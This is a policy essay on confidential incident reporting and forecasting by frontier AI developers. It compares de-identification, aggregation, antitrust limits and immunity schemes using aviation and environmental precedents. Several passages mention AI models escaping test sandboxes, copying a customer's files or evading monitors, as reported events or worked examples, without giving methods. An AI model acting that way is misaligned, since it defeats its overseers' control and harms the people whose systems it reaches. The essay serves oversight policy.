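The administration's critics object to hidden AI rules, even though they disagree about how strict the rules should be. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies can read doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears burdensome rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Semafor also reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for reviews they knew little about.

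A White House spokesperson replied that the government need not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it is unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A Semafor columnist offered a partial defence, arguing that the government does not yet have much of a testing method to hide, and that the reviews mainly give officials a head start on new hacking capabilities, which they would want to keep private anyway.

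That defence justifies hiding test results and attack methods, but not the definition of a covered model. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes this distinction, and recommends restricting dangerous details instead of keeping the whole process secret. Publishing the government's rules would also help with candour, because a company deciding whether to admit a problem needs to know what officials may do next. It would not expose anything the company has reported. The list of trusted partners is a harder case, because releasing it could reveal a developer's customers. But if the government also keeps secret every decision based on company data, the public cannot check whether officials favour particular companies.

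### What to publish

IFP wants developers to publish far more information, including the capabilities of their internal models, how they divide their computing power and how often people review work done by AI. Outside experts could then make their own projections and improve the government's. IFP presents this as a return to an older norm, noting that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020. IFP would reserve some particularly sensitive information for the government, such as breakthroughs unknown to foreign companies.

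The case for publication is strongest for measurements, which outsiders can compare across companies and over time. It is weaker for forecasts, because developers have more reason to skew them when investors and rivals will read them. IFP advises against legal mandates to publish most of this information, and would reserve them for matters such as risk management. A developer could therefore stop publishing a figure when it became awkward. A duty to report confidentially to the government would keep the figure available to officials, and IFP supports such a duty for incidents.

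Governments can combine the two by keeping individual reports secret and publishing totals and summaries, as California will do for incidents from 2027. Moran's bill contains no requirement for a public report, so the public might never learn whether companies were obeying it. With so few developers, even a total can point to one of them, but some useful facts carry little risk:

- the rules and the blank reporting forms
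- how many regular reports were due and how many arrived
- the general kinds of hazard reported
- what the government did in response, described without company secrets

A recipient could also publish individual forecasts after several years, when rivals would gain little from them. Researchers could then see how well each developer had predicted its own progress. But developers who knew this might still choose figures that would look good later, so the delay would have to be long enough that they would care little about this.

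## Removing the reporter's identity

Because so few companies report, governments have to decide how much of a reporter's identity to remove, and which readers to hide it from.

The recipient of a de-identified report normally knows at first who sent it, as NASA does until it returns the identity strip to the pilot. If a report is anonymous, the recipient never knows who sent it and so can't ask the sender questions or tell whether two reports came from the same company. Aggregation combines several reports, which may be signed, into one figure, whereas a de-identified report can still describe a single event in detail.

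### Many pilots, few developers

Pilots are hard to recognise from their reports because so many of them make similar mistakes. Thousands of flights could have produced a typical ASRS report about a misheard clearance. According to Hooey, NASA's analysts edit each report by hand, judging from the context what might identify someone and making dates and times less precise. The edited report can still explain why the pilot misheard.

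There are only about five frontier developers, and their incidents are distinctive. If an editor removed OpenAI's name from a report on the escape of its models in July 2026, the report would still describe how the models escaped and what kind of company they attacked. Even if the event had never become public, rivals might recognise the developer from the amount of computing power, the type of model or the design of the test. The editor could cut the account to "a model left its test environment", but then other developers would not learn which weakness to look for. Even then, a reader guessing at random would be right about one time in five, and a rival that knew it was not involved would be right about one time in four.

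Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with broad categories, each containing enough reports to hide any single one. This loses a lot of useful detail. Charles Billings, who co-wrote the account of ASRS's first quarter, thought the reports were useful for their narratives rather than for counting events.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a company could also learn about a competitor's incident from published category totals by filing carefully chosen reports of its own. Suppose a government publishes a category's total only when the category contains at least three reports. A company that suspects a rival of having had one incident could file two minor reports of the same kind. If the government then publishes a total of three, the company knows that somebody else filed one.

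### How aviation treats an airline's name

The FAA's pooled data programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), hides the identity of companies as well as pilots. It began in 2007 and combines flight recordings and staff reports from airlines with government data such as radar tracks. The data go to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that the FAA calls a "trusted third party". The FAA (2020) told Congress that airlines would not share sensitive data until the programme had rules for protecting it. By 2020, 45 commercial carriers took part, and the programme had access to more than 31 million digital flight records.

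Airlines remove the names of crews and companies before they send the data, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013). MITRE's system also removes details such as the aircraft's tail number when the data arrive. Each airline can compare its own record with a norm drawn from the pooled data, so the system presumably keeps some link between an airline and its data. A board of government and industry representatives must approve every study.

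Removing the reporter's identity works well for hazards that airlines share. One study looked at false or unnecessary terrain warnings in Northern California, and its findings helped identify other places with many such warnings. Analysts needed to know where the planes were, but not which airline owned them. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a flaw in software that several developers use.

Protecting reporters' identities has limited what the FAA's own inspectors can do with the data. In 2013 the FAA did not let them use the confidential data to oversee airlines, and its staff had only about 70 accounts with any access to it. Of the 292 inspectors and analysts in a survey who knew of ASIAS, 74% said that national trends from the data would improve oversight. The FAA had promised to share such trends by 2010 but had postponed this to December 2015. The auditors also found that only five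 of the 76 safety measures identified by a joint government and industry team since 2007 resulted from the confidential data. These findings date from early in the programme, and the FAA has since described much wider use.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, engineers, controllers and others to report dangerous events, and forbids national authorities from recording anyone's personal details in their databases. But for events involving aircraft, the database must include the operator's name and the aircraft's registration and call sign, so the regulator can still see which airline was involved.

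The regulation uses "disidentified" for information without personal data. It uses "anonymisation" for also removing the organisation's name and anything from which a reader could infer it. Outsiders such as manufacturers and researchers normally get only aggregated or anonymised information about other companies' operations, although they can ask for more if they justify it in writing. Governments may publish individual reports only after anonymising them. With five AI developers, few reports of serious incidents could be anonymised, because readers could usually infer the company.

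Pustozerova and colleagues cite the regulation as proof that a law can require reporting without punishing the reporter. That is fair for individuals, and a similar rule could protect an engineer who reports a near miss at an AI company. Such a rule would do less to protect a developer reporting on itself, because the authority would still know the company's name.

### What five forecasts give away

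Suppose five developers each estimate the chance that one of their models will cross some danger threshold within a year. They answer 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%, and the recipient publishes only the mean, 40%.

Each developer can work out the average of the other four answers by multiplying the mean by five to get the total of 200, subtracting its own answer and dividing by four. The developer that answered 80% finds that its rivals average 30%, so it is probably well ahead of them. The developer that answered 10% finds that its rivals average 47.5%, so at least one of them must think the event is almost five times as likely as it does. If the developers that answered 10% and 20% share their answers with each other, they can work out that the other three average about 57%.

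Suppose the developer at 80% withdraws and the others repeat their answers. The mean falls from 40% to 30%. Anyone who sees both means and knows who left can work out that developer's answer by subtracting four times 30 from five times 40, which gives 80.

The calculation is less accurate if the others change their answers. If each of the four raises its answer by five points, the new mean is 35% and the same subtraction gives 60%. The exercise proposed to the EU's taskforce would have rounds six months apart, so most developers would probably revise their answers between rounds. The risk is greater if a developer withdraws just after a round and the recipient publishes a corrected mean.

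This problem is smaller in large groups. If the recipient rounds both means to the nearest whole per cent, the answer a reader recovers can be wrong by up to 4.5 points with five companies, and by up to 43.5 points with 44, the number of airlines in ASIAS in 2013. Rounding alone therefore gives a group of that size a lot of protection.

The mean also gives officials too little warning. If the highest forecast is right, the chance that at least one developer crosses the threshold is at least 80%. An official who sees only the mean knows only that the chance is at least 40%, and could easily prepare too slowly.

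### Testing the remedies

The recipient could publish something other than the exact mean, or change how it collects the answers. The table applies each remedy to the same five forecasts, before and after the developer that forecast 80% leaves.

| Remedy | Published with five | Published with four | What readers learn about the missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | It was 80% |
| Median | 30% | 25% | It was 30% or more |
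| Wide range for the mean | 25–50% | 25–50% | Nothing |
| Minimum of five answers | 40% | Nothing | Nothing |
| One-year delay | 40%, a year late | 30%, a year late | It was 80% a year ago |
| Random noise of about 5 points | About 40% | About 30% | A rough estimate, typically about 32 points out |
| Trusted intermediary, exact mean | 40% | 30% | It was 80% |
| Secure computation, exact mean | 40% | 30% | It was 80% |

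The median, or middle answer, hides outliers from officials as well as rivals. If five developers answer and the median is 30%, it stays at 30% whether the top two answers are 60% and 80% or both 31%. With an odd number of developers, the median is also one developer's actual answer, although readers aren't told whose.

In this example, a wide range fully hides the missing answer, but the mean could rise from 26% to 49% without officials noticing. The recipient could instead publish how many answers fall in each range: two below 25%, one from 25% to 50%, and two above 50%. Officials would then see that two developers think the event more likely than not. But if one of those two leaves, the count above 50% drops to one, and readers learn that its answer was above 50%. If the recipient withheld the count for every range with fewer than three answers, it would have nothing to publish.

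A minimum group size does not stop developers from subtracting their own answers in the first round. It also lets any one of the five stop publication by leaving. Delaying publication does not hinder officials if they see the answers at once, but if they have to wait too, a one-year delay makes a one-year forecast useless as a warning.

Adding noise can hide a single developer's answer while still giving officials a fair idea of the average. If the recipient adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points to each published mean, a reader who tries to recover the missing answer multiplies one error by five and the other by four, so the result is typically off by about 32 points. Noise protects the rivals' average much less, since a developer that subtracts its own answer can typically estimate that average to within about 6 points. Repeating the same question also weakens the protection,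 because readers can average out the errors.

A formal privacy guarantee would need far more noise. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for releasing statistics, scales the noise to how much any one answer could change the result. With five developers, one answer can move the mean by up to 20 percentage points. At a common setting of the standard, the noise would then have a standard deviation of about 28 points, so a true mean of 40% could easily appear as 15% or 65%. With 500 respondents, the standard deviation would be about 0.3 points.

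A trusted intermediary, such as MITRE, can keep the individual answers from the government, but a mean reveals just as much whether the intermediary or the government publishes it. The intermediary can instead give officials all five answers without names and publish only a wide range. It can also take officials' questions to the developer that answered 80% and bring back the replies. However, it holds every answer in one place, where a hacker could steal them, and officials still don't know which company to inspect.

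Secure computation can add up developers' answers without collecting them in one place. Each developer splits its answer into random pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the other participants. The developer at 80% might split its answer into 310, −95, 12, −240 and 93, which add up to 80. Each participant adds the pieces it holds and announces only the sum. The five sums add up to 200, the total of the original answers. Nobody sees another developer's answer unless the other four combine their pieces. An early version of ASIAS had a similar aim but did not use this kind of mathematics. It ran queries across de-identified data on separate private and government servers, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

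The drawback of hiding individual answers from everyone is that nobody can question them. A developer could enter 10% while its managers believed 80%, and the recipient would have no individual forecast to compare with the company's internal documents. This removes an important check on candour. An intermediary that sees each developer's answer and gives officials the full set without names seems better, as long as developers trust it. Officials would still see any outlier, which is what they most need, and rivals would see only a range.

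### What competition law allows

Competition (antitrust) law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict competition, and exchanging plans can make such agreements easier to reach. A developer that puts its own chances at 80% and learns that its rivals average 30% might decide it can slow down without losing its lead. Slowing down could be good for safety, but it would also reduce competition. A forecast that goes only to the government raises much less concern, because no rival receives it.

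In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Pooled forecasts cover the pace of AI development, capabilities and release dates, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether AI companies may coordinate on these subjects.

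In late 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of antitrust law has become a central obstacle to cooperation on AI risks. It quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Meserole said members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect rivals copying their models' abilities, and had not discussed how to counter the copying.

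The article was written by contributors to a bill that would give companies more protection, so it is not neutral. Its complaint that the Justice Department can take months to review a proposed collaboration is also less relevant here, because a forecasting exercise that runs twice a year can wait for a review before it starts.

The bill is H.R. 9914, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The Senate version, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt companies that exchange information about listed AI risks in good faith. The risks include help with biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, and loss of the ability to oversee or shut down a model. AI that improves itself is listed only if this creates a substantial risk of one of the other listed dangers.

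A forecast of when models could help make a biological weapon would probably qualify, but a forecast of when AI will do most of a developer's research might not qualify unless the developers tied it to a listed danger. The companies would have to prove that they shared the information for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with such risks, with no more than an insubstantial part serving any other purpose. Each recipient would also need internal controls to limit other uses. Uses are hard to limit with a forecast, because an executive who has read the average of rivals' forecasts can't forget it when choosing a release date. A developer could reduce the problem by showing the result only to safety staff.

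The exemption for sharing information does not cover exchanges of price or cost information. It therefore might not protect companies that told each other what share of their R&D spending goes on computing, one of the measures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggested for confidential reporting. The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit AI development, but only if the companies first notified the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. They would not have to notify anyone before exchanging forecasts, so they could learn each other's expectations without the government learning them.

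Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had also sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill. Officials have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the largest companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with concerns.

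Such assurances from officials would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is public statements made on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for companies to cooperate on slowing down and leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement.

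The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to the companies doing so together. Public expressions of support may not be enough to prove an agreement. But a private exchange of forecasts would make it harder to distinguish independent decisions from coordinated ones. If a developer read that its rivals expected to reach a threshold late and then postponed its own model, a plaintiff could cite the exchange as evidence of coordination, even if the developer had decided alone.

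The organisers could avoid most of this risk by giving the results only to officials. Developers would then lose access to other developers' safety information, which Kolt and colleagues proposed as one of the rewards for reporting. The organisers could still share technical findings with developers, such as a newly discovered way for models to escape a test environment, because rivals would learn much less about a company's plans from these.

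## Immunity for those who report

Even if an editor removes a developer's name from a report, readers can often guess which of about five companies it describes. A developer therefore has to consider what the government might do once it knows who reported. Under an immunity rule, the government waives some or all of the punishment for the conduct in the report. The AI reporting rules in California, New York and the EU do not offer developers immunity.

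### What each kind of immunity covers

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer misconfigures a network rule during a test. The model uses the gap to leave its sandbox and copies files from a customer's server. The engineer notices two days later, and the company tells the regulator within the week. The company had promised to put a second barrier around such tests but saved $3 million by not building it. The regulator can fine the company $4 million, of which $1 million is for the seriousness of the breach and the rest recovers the $3 million saved. The customer sues for $5 million, and the engineer may lose their job.

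| Protection | Fine | Customer's lawsuit | Finding of a violation | Engineer's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $5 million | Yes | At risk |
| Waiver of the penalty | None | $5 million | Yes | At risk |
| Immunity for the whole act | None | None, if the law also bars private claims | No | At risk, unless the law also binds the employer |
| Reduced penalty | $3 million to $3.25 million | $5 million | Yes | At risk |
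| Protection from the employer | $4 million | $5 million | Yes | Safe |

Pilots who report to NASA can have the penalty waived. The reduced penalty in the table follows the audit policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes. The EPA divides a fine into a "gravity" part and a part that recovers what the company gained by breaking the rule. It waives the whole gravity part if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, and 75% of it otherwise. This gives companies a small reward for good monitoring, since the developer would pay $3 million if its monitoring system had caught the escape and $3.25 million if the engineer had come across it by chance.

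European aviation law bars employers from penalising employees for what they report, except in cases that amount in practice to wilful misconduct or gross negligence, according to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* proposes similar protection for people who report dangers at AI companies to a voluntary federal database. In the example, this would protect the engineer but not the company, which may be the one deciding whether to report.

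None of these protections would stop alarmed officials from restricting sales of the model, which might cost the developer far more than $4 million.

### Denmark's pilots and controllers

Denmark has one of the broadest immunities for individuals. In 1997 a freedom-of-information request forced its aviation regulator to reveal the contents of pilots' reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the regulator's directors (Christensen, 2007). Air traffic controllers were also failing to report when aircraft came too close together, because they feared punishment. The Danish parliament voted unanimously for a new system, which began in August 2001.

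The new law requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report dangerous events, and anyone who doesn't can be fined. Officials may not disclose the reports. People who report within 72 hours are safe from prosecution and from discipline at work, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Employers can still retrain controllers or remove them from duty if the purpose is safety, not punishment.

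In aviation, a report protects only the person who files it. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller gains immunity only by reporting it too. A similar rule for AI would give a developer a reason to report even when it expects the victim of an attack to report first.

Reporting rose after the change. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives an increase of more than 75% in pilots' reports over the first two years, and a total of 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Controllers' reports rose much more. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, counted 980 in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Over the same period, recorded cases of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The increase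 in these cases is more informative because they are one defined type of event, whereas many of the 980 reports described small deviations that nobody had previously needed to report.

Reporting increased, but these counts don't show that immunity caused the increase. Denmark introduced the duty to report, the secrecy and the immunity at the same time, and had no comparison group. Pilots may also have been regaining trust lost in 1997. If they filed 100 reports in 1996 and 50 in 1998, and the number had not recovered before the new law, a 75% increase would bring it to about 88, still below the 1996 level. In that case, much of the increase among pilots could have come from restoring secrecy.

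The reports helped the regulator discover many cases of aircraft straying onto runways, mostly on leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout. The regulator started a campaign in autumn 2002, and such cases in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Total reports averaged about 3,700 a year up to early 2007, close to the 2002 figure, so the fall probably didn't happen because people became less willing to report in general.

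In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off at Amsterdam when they saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Dutch authorities prosecuted three air traffic controllers, and a court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Incident reporting then fell by 50%, according to an account from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, that Moxon relayed in the aviation press. This is also a before-and-after comparison, but here the change was a prosecution, and the reporting system apparently stayed the same. It suggests that waiving penalties would not be enough to keep some people reporting, since reports fell even though the controllers were not punished.

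### When the employer keeps the right to discipline

Employees of US airlines can report through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which individual airlines run with the FAA and the unions. A committee with one representative from each party decides by consensus whether to accept a report. If it does, the FAA generally takes no action against the employee, and the committee looks for a remedy. The committee must reject reports that involve crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsification, and the FAA may use those reports as evidence. Conklin, a lawyer at Adams & Reese, stresses that an employer may still discipline someone whose report the committee has accepted if it has evidence from another source.

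By the end of 2008, disputes between managers and unions over that remaining power to discipline had caused pilots' programmes at American Airlines, Delta, Comair and US Airways to lapse or stop. Pilots at these airlines could still report to NASA and earn a waiver from the FAA, but that did not protect them from discipline by their employer.

In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general made nearly the opposite criticism of ASAP, finding that weak FAA guidance had allowed inconsistent use and potential abuse of the programme. The inspector general wanted the FAA to make clear that ASAP was not an amnesty. The FAA also had no good way of combining the airlines' reports to find national trends, so employees were getting protection while the government learned less than it could have from their reports.

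In 2007 the US Federal Railroad Administration began testing a confidential system for reporting close calls, starting at a Union Pacific site in Nebraska. Workers who report a qualifying event are protected from discipline by the railway and from government penalties. The agency later reported that the number of cars moved between incidents had risen by 31% at one test site, which means incidents per car moved had fallen by about 24%. The incident rate is a more direct measure of safety than the number of reports, but a result from one site cannot rule out other causes for the drop.

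After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the large freight railways promised to join the system. A year later only Norfolk Southern and BNSF had joined, through trials covering about 1,000 and 650 workers respectively. The main obstacle was that the railways wanted to keep the right to discipline workers in some of the cases the workers reported.

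An AI developer might object in the same way to a channel for its engineers. If an engineer disables a safeguard to finish a test sooner and then reports the resulting escape, the developer will want to dismiss that person. A law could allow dismissal for deliberate acts, as ASAP does, but engineers would need to know the exact limits before reporting.

### When a company reports itself

The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, which dates from 1990, covers companies. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once and agrees on a lasting remedy.

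In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used the programme to disclose that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. It kept flying the aircraft for more than a week afterwards, on about 1,450 flights, and an FAA supervisor knew this. When the airline inspected them, it found cracks in several. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. The department's inspector general found that the local FAA office had become too close to the airline. The programme required Southwest to stop the violation, but the official responsible for enforcing that condition did not enforce it.

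The EPA's audit policy provides better evidence than any single case of how often companies abuse immunity, because researchers can compare companies that used the policy with companies that did not. The EPA adopted the policy in 1995, after several companies, including the brewer Coors, received large fines for reporting emissions that regulators might never have found.

To qualify for the reduced penalty, a company must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it, correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent a recurrence. It cannot use the policy for repeated violations or for those that caused or might cause serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003, according to Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*

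Most of the violations they disclosed were minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 self-reported cases, containing about 3,400 violations, with violations the EPA found itself. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17% of those the EPA found. The fines the EPA would have imposed without any reduction were also lower in the self-reported cases. In one batch of 600 violations the EPA publicised, 511 were a telephone company's failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

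This does not prove that companies were hiding serious violations, since the policy excludes some of the worst and EPA inspectors presumably look for serious violations first. But the structure of the fine gives companies a reason to report paperwork violations and conceal the rest. In the sandbox example, a developer with a 10% chance of getting caught faces an expected fine of $400,000 if it conceals the escape, but reporting costs at least $3 million. Considering fines alone, reporting is cheaper only when the chance of getting caught is above 75%. A company pays almost nothing to report a paperwork violation that saved it almost no money, even if the EPA is very unlikely to find it.

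An AI regulator with a similar policy might therefore receive many reports of late forms and incomplete records but few of escaped models. If it measured success by the number of disclosures, as the EPA did in its publicity, it might not notice the imbalance.

### The role of inspections

Short and Toffel found in earlier research that a facility was more likely to report itself if regulators had recently inspected it, taken enforcement action against it or singled it out for closer attention. This fits the calculation above, since each of these events makes concealment look riskier. It suggests that leniency works best alongside a credible threat of detection.

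*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used the policy but whose violations had been discovered. However, inspections had probably uncovered many of the violations in the second group. That group would therefore contain an unusually large number of inspected companies, so the comparison could easily miss an effect of inspections on disclosure.

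Regulators also want to know whether companies that disclose violations behave better afterwards. According to an EPA grant summary, earlier studies suggested that the audit policy did not improve compliance. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) used a stronger design. It matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years, for a total of 19,986 facilities. It compared how the two groups changed over time.

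After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than the matched facilities, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Regulators also inspected them 17% less often. Nearly all of the improvement came from facilities with clean records, whose releases fell by 23%. Facilities with recent violations showed no statistically significant improvement. Regulators seem to have noticed the difference, because they reduced inspections only for facilities with clean records.

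Unlike the Danish counts, this design can support a causal claim, because it includes similar facilities that did not disclose. But a new manager might both disclose old violations and improve maintenance, in which case the disclosure would not have caused the improvement. The release data are also self-reported. And the study measures the effect of disclosing and promising to keep auditing, not the effect of immunity, since it does not compare facilities that were offered leniency with facilities that were not. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the final version, found that disclosers also improved their legal compliance.

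Short later found that watching companies worked better than warning them in getting them to keep such promises, according to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. A regulator that responded to candid reports by inspecting less could therefore lose some of the benefit, particularly with a developer that has had several incidents.

### Does immunity weaken deterrence?

Critics of immunity object that a company has less reason to prevent a violation if it can avoid punishment by reporting it. In theory, a regulator can solve this problem by charging companies for the violations they report. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) shows that self-reporting can save the government the cost of finding offenders and replace an uncertain penalty with a certain one. In the sandbox example, the regulator could charge $400,000 for a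 reported escape, equal to the expected fine for a hidden one. The developer would have as much reason as before to prevent escapes, and the regulator would not have to search for those the developer reported.

If a developer has to spend $100,000 on monitoring for each escape it finds, monitoring and reporting cost it less than not monitoring only when the charge for a report is below $300,000. The regulator therefore has to give up some deterrence to get the report. But if it charges nothing, a developer can leave out the second barrier, report each escape and keep the $3 million it saved. A regulator that detects more hidden incidents gives up less deterrence, because it can charge more for a report without making concealment cheaper than reporting.

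By August 2001, 21 American states had given companies limited or sweeping immunity for environmental violations that they reported. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) followed industries in each state from 1989 to 2003, controlling for lasting differences between them and for nationwide changes over time. It found that limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. Government inspections also fell under limited immunity and rose under sweeping immunity.

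This is the most direct evidence on the objection, because it compares different immunity laws and measures pollution instead of reports. But states chose their own laws, and those with worsening pollution or a powerful industry might have been more likely to adopt sweeping immunity. Guerrero and Innes also cite research by Stafford showing that state policies of this kind generally made companies more likely to disclose. Together, the studies suggest that generous immunity can increase both the number of reports and the harm they describe.

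Another objection is that a company can gain immunity for a fault it knowingly left in place. It might discover that its sandbox leaks, keep using it for six months because fixing it would delay a model, and then report the fault as newly discovered just before an inspection.

Lawmakers usually respond by setting a deadline, listing exclusions and requiring the company to fix the fault. Under the EPA's terms, the company in this example would lose its reduction because it missed the 21-day deadline. But the regulator has to find out when the company actually discovered the fault. According to Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*, the EPA's inspector general concluded in 2022 that the agency lacked adequate checks on whether disclosures qualified for the policy. An AI law could require developers to keep dated records of test failures, and could withdraw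 immunity from any company that alters or deletes them.

The duty to fix is harder to apply to AI. A factory can normally replace a leaking tank within 60 days, but a developer may not know how to stop a model from evading its monitors, and the only certain remedy may be to stop using the model. The Danish rules would count this as a safety measure, like removing a controller from duty, and not as a punishment. But losing the use of the model could hurt the developer much more than any fine, so immunity would do little to encourage it to report the problem.

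A 2004 guide by GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group, gives arguments for and against punishing negligence, which bear on whether immunity should exclude it. The threat of punishment may make people take more care, but a negligent person is by definition unaware of the risk and so may be impossible to deter. The second argument is weaker for companies, because they can pay for monitoring that makes them aware of risks. The guide also describes a "substitution test", which asks whether someone with similar training and experience would have acted in the same way. The test suits an engineer who misread a network rule better than it suits a developer, because a developer can be compared only with a few rivals. If they all used a single barrier, the test would excuse a developer that did the same, even though the practice is bad.

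### A safe harbour for forecasts

Immunity for a forecast has to work differently, because a company that predicts a dangerous model mainly needs protection in case the prediction is wrong, and has not yet done anything that needs forgiving. The "safe harbour" in the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies this kind of protection against investors' lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as earnings forecasts.

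A company can qualify in two main ways. It can label the statement as a forecast and add meaningful warnings about what might make it wrong. It also qualifies if the investors suing it fail to prove that it actually knew the statement was false or misleading. The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the government can still act against a dishonest forecast. It doesn't cover statements made in connection with a company's first public sale of shares.

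Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies before and after the law. In the year after it passed, more of them issued forecasts of earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts per company rose. The forecasts did not become noticeably less accurate. Nearly every listed company gained the protection at the same time, so the study had no unprotected companies for comparison, and the technology boom of the 1990s might also have encouraged forecasts. But the increase was larger among companies that had faced a higher risk of lawsuits, as one would expect if the law had caused it.

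Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2002) compared American companies with those in Canada, where investors sue less often. Canadian companies forecast more often, more precisely and further ahead, but they tended to do so when earnings were rising. American companies were relatively more likely to issue a forecast when their earnings were falling, perhaps because they feared lawsuits if they kept quiet about bad news. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of lawsuits. Still, it suggests that a government should not assume that more forecasts will include more bad news.

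A safe harbour for AI forecasts could copy the rule about actual knowledge. If a developer predicted that its models would reach a danger threshold in 2029 and they reached it in 2027, the developer would face no penalty unless the government could show that its managers had not believed the forecast. Copying the rule about warnings would be a mistake, because some American courts have held that adequate warnings protect a company even if it knew its forecast was false. The warnings may still help investors, but an official who asked what the company really believed would not have been told.

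### Protecting the disclosure but not the conduct

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, rejects immunity. Developers who complied with its rules would get no safe harbour and no presumption against liability under state law. However, the blueprint rules out penalising a developer "for a truthful disclosure alone". Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep the required records, but not for filing mistakes they found and corrected in good faith.

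In the sandbox example, the regulator could not fine the developer for admitting to the escape but could still fine it for leaving out the second barrier. Under the blueprint, a filing can also prompt an examination of the company and count as evidence of whether it followed its safety framework. The developer would therefore face the full $4 million fine and the customer's lawsuit, as in the first row of the table. This preserves deterrence but relies on inspections and penalties to make concealment more expensive than reporting.

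The group's position is easier to defend politically. A reader who replied to Accascina's article in CircleID doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity for AI companies after a summer of escapes. The environmental evidence also supports caution about broad immunity for companies, particularly those with poor records. But it supports limited immunity too, such as the EPA's reduced fines for companies that find and report their own violations, and the blueprint has no equivalent.

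The blueprint's quarterly filings mainly cover the automation of AI research, which is generally legal. A developer that truthfully reports that AI now does half of its research has usually broken no rule, so protecting only the disclosure removes most of the risk of a fine. The same would be true of an honest forecast. But the blueprint does not prevent the government from using a truthful filing to justify new restrictions on the developer's research or models.

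## Limits on what government may do with a report

A use limit restricts what a government or court may do with a report but, unlike immunity, leaves the reported conduct punishable. A regulator bound by a use limit can still fine a developer for a violation if it proves the violation with other evidence.

In the sandbox example, a developer that conceals a model's escape has a 10% chance of a $4 million fine, for an expected fine of $400,000. If a use limit works perfectly, a report makes the regulator no more likely to prove its case. The expected fine is then still $400,000 if the developer reports, and the developer has as much reason as before to prevent escapes.

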